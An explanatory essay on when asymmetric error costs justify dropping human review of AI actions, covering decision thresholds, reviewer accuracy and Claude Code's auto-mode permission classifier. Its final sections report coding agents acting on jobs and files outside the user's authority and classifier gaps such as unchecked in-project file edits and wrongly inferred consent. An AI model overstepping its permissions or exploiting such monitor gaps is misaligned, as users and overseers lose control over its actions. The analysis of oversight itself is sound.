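# When asymmetric error costs justify removing human review of AI actions

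## The argument that one kind of error is cheap

In human review of an AI system, a person checks each of the system's decisions and can change it before it takes effect. Review takes time and money, so organisations that run AI systems look for decisions that can go without it. One common justification, based on asymmetric error costs, is that the system can make two kinds of error, that one does far less harm than the other, and that a reviewer would mostly be there to catch the less harmful kind.

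Smartwatches that detect cardiac arrest fit this description well. After a cardiac arrest outside a hospital, an ambulance normally sets out only once a witness calls for one, and *Investigating Users' Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection* calls this dependence on a witness the weakest link in the chain of survival. Several research groups therefore want the watch to detect the arrest and place the call by itself. Google's Pixel Watch 3 already uses machine learning to detect a loss of pulse, as *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* notes. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, a pilot study, gives figures for two research detectors. One, from the DETECT project, caught 98% of arrests and correctly classified 99.9% of the minutes without an arrest. A year has 525,600 minutes, so an error in one minute out of a thousand would produce 526 false alarms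 per wearer per year, or about three every two days. The other detector, from the HEART-SAFE consortium, caught 90.3% of arrests and would raise 511 false alarms a year.

The case for letting such a system act alone runs as follows:

1. The system can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm or act when it should not have (a false positive), or it can do nothing when it should have acted (a false negative, or miss).
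2. A miss may cost a life, while a false positive costs a little time or trouble.
3. The system rarely misses, so nearly all of its errors are false positives.
4. A person who checks each alarm can therefore do little except remove cheap errors, and the check takes time and may hold up a true alarm.
5. So no person need check it.

The second premise has a well-developed theory behind it. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, used it to explain why the body produces so much needless anxiety, pain and coughing. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, and staying put costs 10,000 calories if there is one. Running pays whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and still normal. (Strictly, that share holds for noises right at the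 1% mark; clearer signs of a lion bring it down.)

However, the calculation compares only running and staying. An organisation that deploys an AI system can also have a person review the action first. A rule that justifies acting on a 1% chance does not settle whether to have that review, which depends on whether the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of doing it. Most of the difficulty lies in the step from the third premise to the conclusion.

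### Measuring the two errors

For example, a system might screen 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. The base rate, or share of cases that are real, is then 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches. At 95% sensitivity, it catches 95 and misses 5. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves alone. At 95% specificity, it raises false alarms in 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, or 495.

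| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system raises 590 alarms, 95 of which are correct, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) is 16%.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, distinguishes the false positive rate from the share of alarms that are false, two quantities that people often confuse. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. In the example, it is 5%, but 84% of alarms are false. A supplier who advertises a 5% false positive rate and a nurse who complains that five alarms in six are false may both be describing the same machine accurately.

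The base rate accounts for the gap. The same system's alarms are right 68% of the time when one case in ten is real, but only about 2% of the time when one case in a thousand is. Approved products show the same effect. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of an algorithm with European and American clearance that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans made for other reasons. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%, but in a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of the scans it flags are false alarms.

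Most such systems produce an estimated probability, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so the right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, where a false positive inconveniences the patient and a miss may be fatal. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the system should act on any probability above 1%. The ratio is the same in Nesse's lion example, where an animal that runs for nothing wastes 100 calories and one that wrongly stays loses 9,900 more than it would have lost by running.

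Where engineers apply that ratio also matters. They commonly build it into training by penalising misses 99 times as heavily as false alarms. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the model normally and adjusting its predictions afterwards. On the pneumonia task, the later adjustment did better in every run, even when they scored both methods by the 99-to-1 standard. Heavy weighting pushes all the predictions up and weakens the training signal for telling sick lungs from healthy ones. A developer who reports having trained a model to err on the safe side may therefore have made it worse at telling the cases apart.

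The ratio also gives a quick check on whether false positives are "cheap" overall. The table has 495 false positives and 5 misses, or 99 to 1. If each miss is 99 times as bad as each false positive, the two kinds of error do equal harm in total. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, false positives account for about two thirds of the harm, even though each one does far less harm than a miss.

### Three versions of the argument

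People who call false positives "cheap" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a wrong action is harmless in itself, that someone can undo it, or that the system decides only the easy side of the question and passes the rest to a person.

An error may be harmless only because a human reviews it, as with false alerts from software that detects bleeding in the brain. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that around 40 to 50% of the software's alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. It rates this burden as manageable because an alert only brings a radiologist to the scan sooner and does not itself lead to a wrong treatment. That is plausible, but the false alert is harmless largely because a radiologist still reads the scan before anyone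 treats the patient. Without the radiologist, the same alert would become a wrong diagnosis. A false alert also makes other scans wait longer. The meta-analysis supports moving scans without an alert down the list, although a small share of them, under 2% in a typical emergency department, do contain a bleed. Anyone who argues that an error is harmless has to show that the wrong action triggers nothing further and takes nothing from anyone else.

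Canada's federal policy on automated decisions, the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, sorts them into four levels of impact, from effects that are "reversible and brief" to effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper ones. The level is assigned by a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A decision that is easy to reverse can still score high, because the tool's 65 questions about risk also cover rights, health, economic interests and the quality of the data.

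The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and to tell clients how they can challenge a decision. These duties matter because somebody has to notice a mistake, have a way to report it, and get it corrected before the harm becomes permanent. If an office wrongly stops a tenant's benefit in March and pays the arrears in June, the tenant may have lost their flat in May. So a defender of this version of the argument needs evidence about how many errors are found and how quickly, as well as evidence that they can be corrected in principle.

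The remaining version of the argument limits what the system may decide. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds. The system accepts cases that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and escalates the rest, meaning it hands them to people. If people judge perfectly, as the model assumes, false positives can arise only among the cases the system accepted alone. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the same point in terms of error costs. Because a wrong "yes" is a false positive and a wrong "no" is a false negative, the system's answer determines which kind of error it risks. A system that may say only "yes" on its own can therefore make only false positives without review.

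That is a safeguard if the system's probabilities are accurate enough to separate easy cases from hard ones, and if the people who receive the hard ones have time for them and judge them well. The decisions left unreviewed must also be the ones where errors do less harm. In the table, a system that acts alone on its alarms and escalates everything else saves the staff 590 of 10,000 checks, while one that clears cases alone and escalates its alarms saves them 9,410. The second system saves far more work, but its unreviewed errors are the five misses, which are the more harmful kind. The argument that false positives do little harm doesn't support that arrangement, which needs proof that misses are rare.

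Such proof is harder to get than a headline figure suggests. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested an algorithm that looks for retinal damage in photographs of the eyes of 1,051 patients with diabetes. The algorithm flagged 271 patients, including all 25 whose retinal disease was moderate or worse, the level that calls for a referral. That is a sensitivity of 100%, although more than 90% of the flags were false by that standard. With only 25 such patients, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 86.3%, and 15 of the patients the algorithm did not flag lacked a complete check. When the researchers also counted mild disease, sensitivity on the same photographs fell to 59.5%.

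### What "removing the human" can mean

Only review before an action can prevent an error from taking effect. An organisation that gives up this review can have staff check every decision afterwards, have them check only a sample, or have nobody check at all. People describe all three as taking the human out of the loop.

A full retrospective review avoids delay but saves little labour. It helps only with actions that someone can undo. A supervisor who reads through yesterday's emergency calls cannot give the ambulance crew back the hour it lost. Checking a sample takes far less labour and measures the system's error rate, but it does not correct errors outside the sample. It also measures false alarms better than misses. If staff check a tenth of the cases in the table, they see 59 alarms, about 50 of them false, and quickly learn how often the alarms are wrong. They also see 941 cleared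 cases, but there is about a 59% chance that these include none of the five misses. With no review at all, an organisation learns of its errors only from the people affected, who may complain about a needless action but often do not know about a miss.

Review before the action can also be much lighter than the fourth premise assumes. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* tested a smartwatch that sounds or vibrates before calling for help, so that the wearer can cancel the call. Wearers could cancel almost all the alarms within 10 to 20 seconds. This is full human review, because a person can stop the action before it takes effect. It delays the call in a true case by only those seconds, because a wearer in cardiac arrest cannot press the button to cancel. According to the security trade magazine SDM (2026), some car-crash alert services use a trained operator for this review, who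 looks at the crash data and asks whether anyone at the scene needs help before alerting the emergency number.

### Who bears the error, and how many there are

An error that matters little to one party can also harm another. In the winter of 2022–23, iPhones with a new crash-detection feature began to call 911 when their owners fell over on ski slopes. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reported 15 to 20 automated calls a day in Colorado's Pitkin County alone. A false call slightly embarrasses the skier and costs the phone's maker almost nothing. But Trina Dummer, who then ran the 911 centre in the state's Summit County, said that the calls were "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it".

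The party that sets an alarm's threshold is often not the party that responds to the alarm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats organisations that make decisions by algorithm as agents of the public whose private interests may conflict with the public's. It proposes that a lopsided pattern of errors should itself create a rebuttable presumption that the organisation owes the public more disclosure. An operator who follows the argument that one kind of error matters little will produce such a pattern, and nobody can tell from the error rates alone whether it reflects society's error costs or only the operator's.

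A separate difficulty is the argument's tacit assumption that each additional false positive does the same harm as the first. One needless ambulance call is a nuisance, but a million watches with DETECT's error rate would place about 1.4 million needless calls a day. *Beyond the Model*, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease, expects a typical mass campaign that requires high sensitivity to produce hundreds or thousands of unnecessary referrals, each of which takes up an appointment.

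Automatic fire alarms made up 34% of the incidents that London's fire crews attended in 2025, about 47,500 calls. Fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential alarms turned out to be fires, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*. Between 7am and 8.30pm, the brigade now waits for a person to confirm a fire by phone before sending a crew, except at homes, hospitals, schools, prisons and certain other buildings, where it still responds immediately.

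## When a review is worth its cost

London Fire Brigade's phone call is a human review that takes a few minutes and usually saves a crew a wasted journey. At a home or a hospital, those few minutes could matter far more. Any decision about review depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, how bad each kind of error is, how much time and effort the check takes, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

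### Acting or staying silent

A system with no reviewer can only raise an alarm or stay silent. Suppose it estimates a probability p that the danger is real. Let F be the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

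p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out the algebra. In the pneumonia example, F is 1 and M is 99, so the threshold is 1%.

A system that follows the rule will often act as if something were true when it is probably false. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. In his illustrative figures, refusing a legitimate payment of any size costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%, but a $10 payment only once it passes 40%.

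Only the ratio between the two costs matters here. If F and M both become ten times larger, the threshold stays where it was.

The two costs must also be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigned 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to turning away a defaulter. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for a refusal should be equal. The table mixed a forgone profit (the 1) with an actual loss (the 5). An organisation makes a similar mistake if it counts all the harm of a miss but only its own share of the harm of a false alarm.

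### Adding the option to ask a person

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition machine should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c. The machine should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − c or lower. If declining means asking a person, and asking costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should ask whenever its confidence is 80% or lower. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never ask if asking costs more than half as much as an error.

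Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease that determine whether a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where the result could change what the doctor does. Likewise, a human review has no value, however little effort it takes, if the reviewer would let the system's decision stand whatever they found.

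Chow's rule, in its basic form, treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, by Haoran Yu, Lifei Liu and Danping Zhang, includes both. Let R be the price of one review and a the reviewer's accuracy. The reviewer is wrong with probability 1 − a. That mistake is a miss if the danger is real and a false positive if it is not, so:

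expected cost of review = R + (1 − a) × [p × M + (1 − p) × F]

A review is worthwhile when its expected cost is less than that of the best automatic action. Yu, Liu and Zhang present this comparison as standard in their field.

### A worked example

In this example, costs are measured in reviews, so R is 1. A miss costs 100, the reviewer is 95% accurate, and the case has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5 reviews.

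If a false alarm costs 1, an automatic alarm has an expected cost of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. Review has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.95), or about 1.30, so the system should raise the alarm without human review.

If a false alarm costs 3, the automatic alarm costs 2.85 and review costs 1 + 0.05 × (5 + 2.85), or about 1.39. Now the check pays for itself twice over, although a miss is still 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even price of a false alarm:

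break-even F = [R + (1 − a) × p × M] / [a × (1 − p)]

In the example, this is 1.25 / 0.9025, or about 1.4 reviews. The table shows two more cases with the same reviewer and the same 5% chance of danger.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Stay silent | Alarm automatically | Review first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.30 | Automatic alarm |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 2.85 | 1.39 | Review |
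| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 9.50 | 3.98 | Review |
| 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 2.85 | 3.64 | Automatic alarm |

In the first and third rows, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so Elkan's threshold is just under 1% in both. Yet the system should act alone in the first row and ask a person in the third. The ratio between the two errors determines when to raise an alarm, but whether a person should check it depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a review.

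The formula also implies that if a false alarm costs less than a review, no case is worth reviewing, however terrible a miss would be, as long as the system raises an alarm whenever p is above Elkan's threshold. This is because an automatic alarm can never have an expected cost above F, and a review can never cost less than R. This is the sound part of the argument that one kind of error costs little. To use it, a defender has to show that a false alarm costs less than the few minutes of staff time that would prevent it, not just that it costs less than a death.

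Letting a fallible person cancel alarms becomes more dangerous as misses get worse. The reviewer in the example wrongly cancels one true alarm in 20. The second row favors review, but in the last row a miss is ten times worse, so each wrong cancellation costs 1,000 and autonomy is the better choice.

That result depends on the reviewer erring equally often on true and false alarms, and real reviewers may well not. Suppose a cautious one cancels only 1% of true alarms but lets 30% of false ones through. In the last row, review by this person costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.86, or about 2.36, which is again less than the automatic alarm costs. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separately counting the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct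 outputs they needlessly change, and the cases they pass on unresolved.

Yu, Liu and Zhang also derive the accuracy a reviewer needs to break even. Sending a group of cases to a person raises the number of correct decisions only if the person is right more often than the system on those cases. The system's overall accuracy is the wrong comparison because a system usually escalates its hardest cases, where it is less accurate than average. In their test, the break-even accuracy was 93.05%. Simulated reviewers who were 95% accurate raised the share of correct decisions from 92.7% to 93.6%, while those who were 90% accurate lowered it to 91.3%.

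This break-even point treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it can mislead when their costs differ. In the second row of the table, alarms are right only 5% of the time. A reviewer who was right 10% of the time would make more correct decisions than the automatic alarm, but would cancel nine true alarms in ten. At that row's costs, a reviewer must be at least 76% accurate for review to be worth its cost.

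### One rule for "danger" and another for "safe"

Asymmetric error costs can justify acting without review on one of the system's answers and rule it out for the other. Suppose the reviewer is always right, a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm costs as much as 3. If the system answers "danger", the only possible error is a false alarm, so review is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong. If it answers "safe", the only possible error is a miss, so review is worthwhile when that chance exceeds 1 in 100. Yu, Liu and Zhang give these thresholds as 0.333 and 0.01.

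The system should clear cases by itself when the probability of danger is below 1%, raise alarms by itself when it is above 67%, and escalate everything between. So it may act alone when it is 90% sure of danger, but has to ask when it is 90% sure of safety. If the reviewer is 95% accurate, the escalation range narrows to between 1.2% and 24%. Most of the narrowing is at the upper end, where danger is so likely that the harm from mistakenly cancelled alarms outweighs the benefit of avoiding false ones. If a false alarm costs only 1, the range disappears.

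Review should be compared with the best automatic action, which may differ from the system's default. Many classifiers, including the one that Yu, Liu and Zhang use, answer "danger" only when its probability is above 50%, so they answer "safe" when it is 5%. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, answering "safe" then has an expected cost of 5, compared with 1.30 for review. An operator who compares only these two options hires reviewers, even though an automatic alarm would have an expected cost of 0.95.

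Asymmetric costs also change which cases reviewers should look at first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* shows that when all errors count equally, the most valuable cases to review are those nearest 50%. With unequal costs, they are the cases nearest Elkan's threshold, which is 2.9% at costs of 100 and 3. A perfect review there saves about 1.9 reviews' worth of expected harm, compared with 0.5 at 50%. Staff told to review the "uncertain" cases around 50% would therefore spend their time on the wrong ones.

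### What one review costs

R includes the reviewer's wages and any harm that delaying the alarm does to people in real danger. In the worked example, suppose the delay does a fifth as much harm as a miss, or 20. Only 5% of cases are real, so the delay adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to R, which doubles it. The second row of the table would still favour review, at 2.39 against 2.85, but a slightly longer delay would reverse that.

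The cost of a review also rises when staff are busy, because time spent on one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of AI drafts and counts the extra waiting as part of the cost of each check. When the queue is busier, a draft must be more likely to contain an error to be worth reading. An alarm that is worth checking on a quiet morning may therefore not be worth checking on a busy evening. An operator who calculates R from hourly pay alone will set it too low.

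The benefit of a review to the operator also varies. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a review is most valuable where the person's judgement adds relevant information that the AI's output lacks.

Using a better system is sometimes cheaper than adding a reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as both drafters and reviewers. Drafts from a cheaper model plus a review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model work alone, and no errors got through either way. In another part of the study, the AI reviewer was given the true error rate and the costs. It nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even point. These results do not transfer directly to human reviewers, who may not do the arithmetic.

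### The Columbia River test

Yu, Liu and Zhang tested the rule on a real prediction task. Water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon, and their classifier used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would exceed that temperature on a given day. They trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days between August and November from 2015 onwards. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at 3 times. These ratios were illustrative, and they did not measure what either error costs a fishery. The reviewer was simulated and made no errors in the main comparison.

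| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, default cut-off of 50% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Automatic, cut-off set from the error costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence | 31% | 0.416 |
| Separate model that estimates the risk of error | 44% | 0.567 |
| Review of every day | 100% | 1.000 |

(The first figure follows from their statement that the separate model cost 78.4% less than the classifier alone.)

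Moving the cut-off removed more than three quarters of the cost without involving anyone. The resulting automatic system also cost less than having a perfect expert review all the days. Both results favour the argument for autonomy, but selective review using Chow's rule did better still. It sent fewer than a third of the days to the expert and cut the remaining cost by 30%.

The separate model was more sophisticated and ranked days by their risk of error slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it cost more to use. Applying the rule to "safe" days required it to distinguish an error risk just under 1% from one just over 1%. With only 1,195 past days to learn from, about 98 of which contained an error, it sent too many days to review. Estimating risks that small requires much larger samples, and a high cost for a miss always lowers the threshold to where data are scarcest.

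The savings also depended on the reviewer's accuracy. When the simulated expert was only 70% accurate, the policy built around the separate model cost 1.994 a day. Including the expert's accuracy in the policy reduced this to 1.563, because the policy then requested review less often. In both cases, the operator would have done far better with the automatic cut-off at 0.596 and no reviewer.

Yu, Liu and Zhang then applied the same classifier, without retraining, to ten other river stations. It was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station. Chow's rule, which had the lowest cost on the Columbia, sent only 8% to 36% of those days to a person and did not have the lowest cost at any of the ten stations. The full system had a safeguard that set the risk of error to at least 50% on any day whose data looked unlike the training data. The safeguard flagged every day at all ten stations,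 so every day went to review at a cost of 1. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time.

The safeguard worked by stopping automation entirely, which is reasonable on an unfamiliar river but which an operator could not sustain for long. A calculation that justifies autonomy at one site is therefore weak evidence for autonomy at the next, even when the software and error costs are identical. The Columbia task was also fairly easy. A model that used only the month was right on 94.1% of days, more often than the classifier.

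### Whether the probabilities are right

All these rules take p as given. If the system's probabilities are too confident, it acts alone on cases it should escalate, and if they are too cautious, it wastes reviewers' time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

They also measured how language models decide whether to escalate. Eight models, none of them among today's strongest, made predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model was told how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case, then chose whether to act on its own prediction or hand the case over. The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%, so the model often acted alone even when the rule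 was barely better than chance. For two others the estimate was above 100%, because they handed over most cases even when the stated accuracy was high. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted this threshold.

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should act on its own only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Without help, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating in 64.7% of cases. Stating the cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised this to 87.1%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to write out the expected-cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of task it had not seen in training. When they removed the statement of accuracy from its prompt, it made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. A model can learn the break-even calculation more easily than it can learn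 how often it is wrong.

Developers can also distort the probabilities by trying to be careful. In the pneumonia example, building the 99-to-1 penalty into training backfired. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Autor and colleagues compared that method with the later adjustment. They ran each five times on chest X-rays and on a standard set of everyday images, and scored both by the 99-to-1 penalty.

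On average, adjusting afterwards reduced the penalty by 7.0% for pneumonia, 6.2% for collapsed lungs, 4.5% for enlarged hearts and 1.4% for infiltration, a type of cloudy patch in the lung. The reduction was 27% for pictures of cats and 15% for maple trees, the hardest classes in the image data. The final yes-or-no decisions improved less, by 5.8% for pneumonia and not at all for enlarged hearts or infiltration.

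Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that training combines. A model has to learn what distinguishes sick lungs from healthy ones, and it has to choose an answer based on that. The 99-to-1 penalty gives the right incentive for choosing but too weak an incentive for learning. In the extreme case where only misses count, the model can avoid every penalty by always answering "pneumonia", without learning anything.

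Weighted training also inflates the probabilities, which distorts decisions about review. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, a model that responds perfectly to a 99-to-1 penalty outputs 99q / (99q + 1 − q). For a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia, that is 84%. With a miss at 100 and a false alarm at 3, an operator who takes the 84% at face value will let the system raise the alarm without review, because the number is above the 67% cut-off for automatic alarms. At the true 5%, the case should go to a reviewer. An operator who knows the weighting can reverse the formula, but that does not restore what the model failed to learn.

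Autor and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary training followed by the adjustment, much as Elkan did in 2001. Both steps are necessary. In the X-ray and image tests, a model given ordinary training but no adjustment did worse by the 99-to-1 standard than one trained with the costs built in. The tests covered only single classifications of images, and Autor and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for systems that make a series of connected decisions or receive data unlike their training data.

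## What human reviewers catch

In many cases, a reviewer is worth paying for if they are right 95% of the time but not if they are right 70% of the time. An organisation can find out how accurate its reviewers are by planting errors among ordinary cases and counting how many they stop. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published such a test for coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and contact other services to complete a programming task.

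### Permission prompts and auto mode

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the user each action and waits for a yes or no. A busy user may answer hundreds of these prompts in a day, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

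Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode hands these approvals to a second AI model, the classifier. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because a programmer can find and reverse them in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first pass, set to err towards blocking, clears most of them, and a slower pass that reasons step by step re-examines whatever the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something it should block.

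When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops and asks the user. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in recent versions it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

An agent can usually recover from a wrongly blocked command with one retry, but a dangerous command that gets through may destroy the user's production database. That asymmetry can justify blocking commands without human review, but not approving them without it. Anthropic's case for automatic approval therefore depends on the claim that human reviewers were catching very little.

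### The planted-command test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

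The testers stopped six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier stopped 800 that the testers allowed. This implies that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. On these figures, adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat.

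Such low detection rates greatly raise the break-even point for review. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that every dangerous command would run without review. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of them prevents about one per 7,400 prompts, so review is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous command outweighs the burden of 7,400 reviews. At a detection rate of 5%, the figure is 20,000 reviews, and at 89% it is about 1,100.

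The 13.6% is a less certain estimate for working programmers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people who know that an environment is artificial have less reason to fear a bad command. A developer with a live customer database on the same machine may well read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and commissioned the study, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Still, only a very large correction would bring 13.6% close to 89%.

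Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish that, because if 97% of commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer will also approve 97% of them. Users' responses to plans are more informative. When Claude Code asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently do read and object when they can judge what they are being asked.

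Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. If the systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (7.2 sessions per 100,000, against 6.3). Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to review changes to production systems by hand, which moves the riskiest work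 into the manual group when they follow it. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, but that doesn't resolve either problem.

Anthropic also cites two outside tests that used deliberate attacks. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against recent Claude models was only 0.09%, so most of the protection in that evaluation came from the models themselves. Anthropic gives no human detection rate for either test, so the results don't show whether people or the classifier review better.

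### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Clearly dangerous commands are easy for a classifier to catch, but agents more often go wrong by doing slightly more than the user meant. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions of this kind by agents working for its own staff. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so the set partly reflects what attentive people catch.

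In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the AI overwrite the shared history. Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

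*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests where this judgement fails. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers, and some of the matching jobs belong to somebody else. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them on targets outside the user's authority. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81%.

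The classifier never received 51 of those 115 because the agent made the change by editing a file inside the project folder, which auto mode permits without a check. In the test environment, those files held the records of jobs and stored data, so editing one had the same effect as running a delete command. A better classifier would not have stopped any of the 51, since the fault lay in the rule about which actions to check. The justification for that rule was that a programmer can reverse a file edit later.

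The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined. It therefore blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the benchmark to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They did not test human reviewers on it, so the 81% does not show that a person would have done better.

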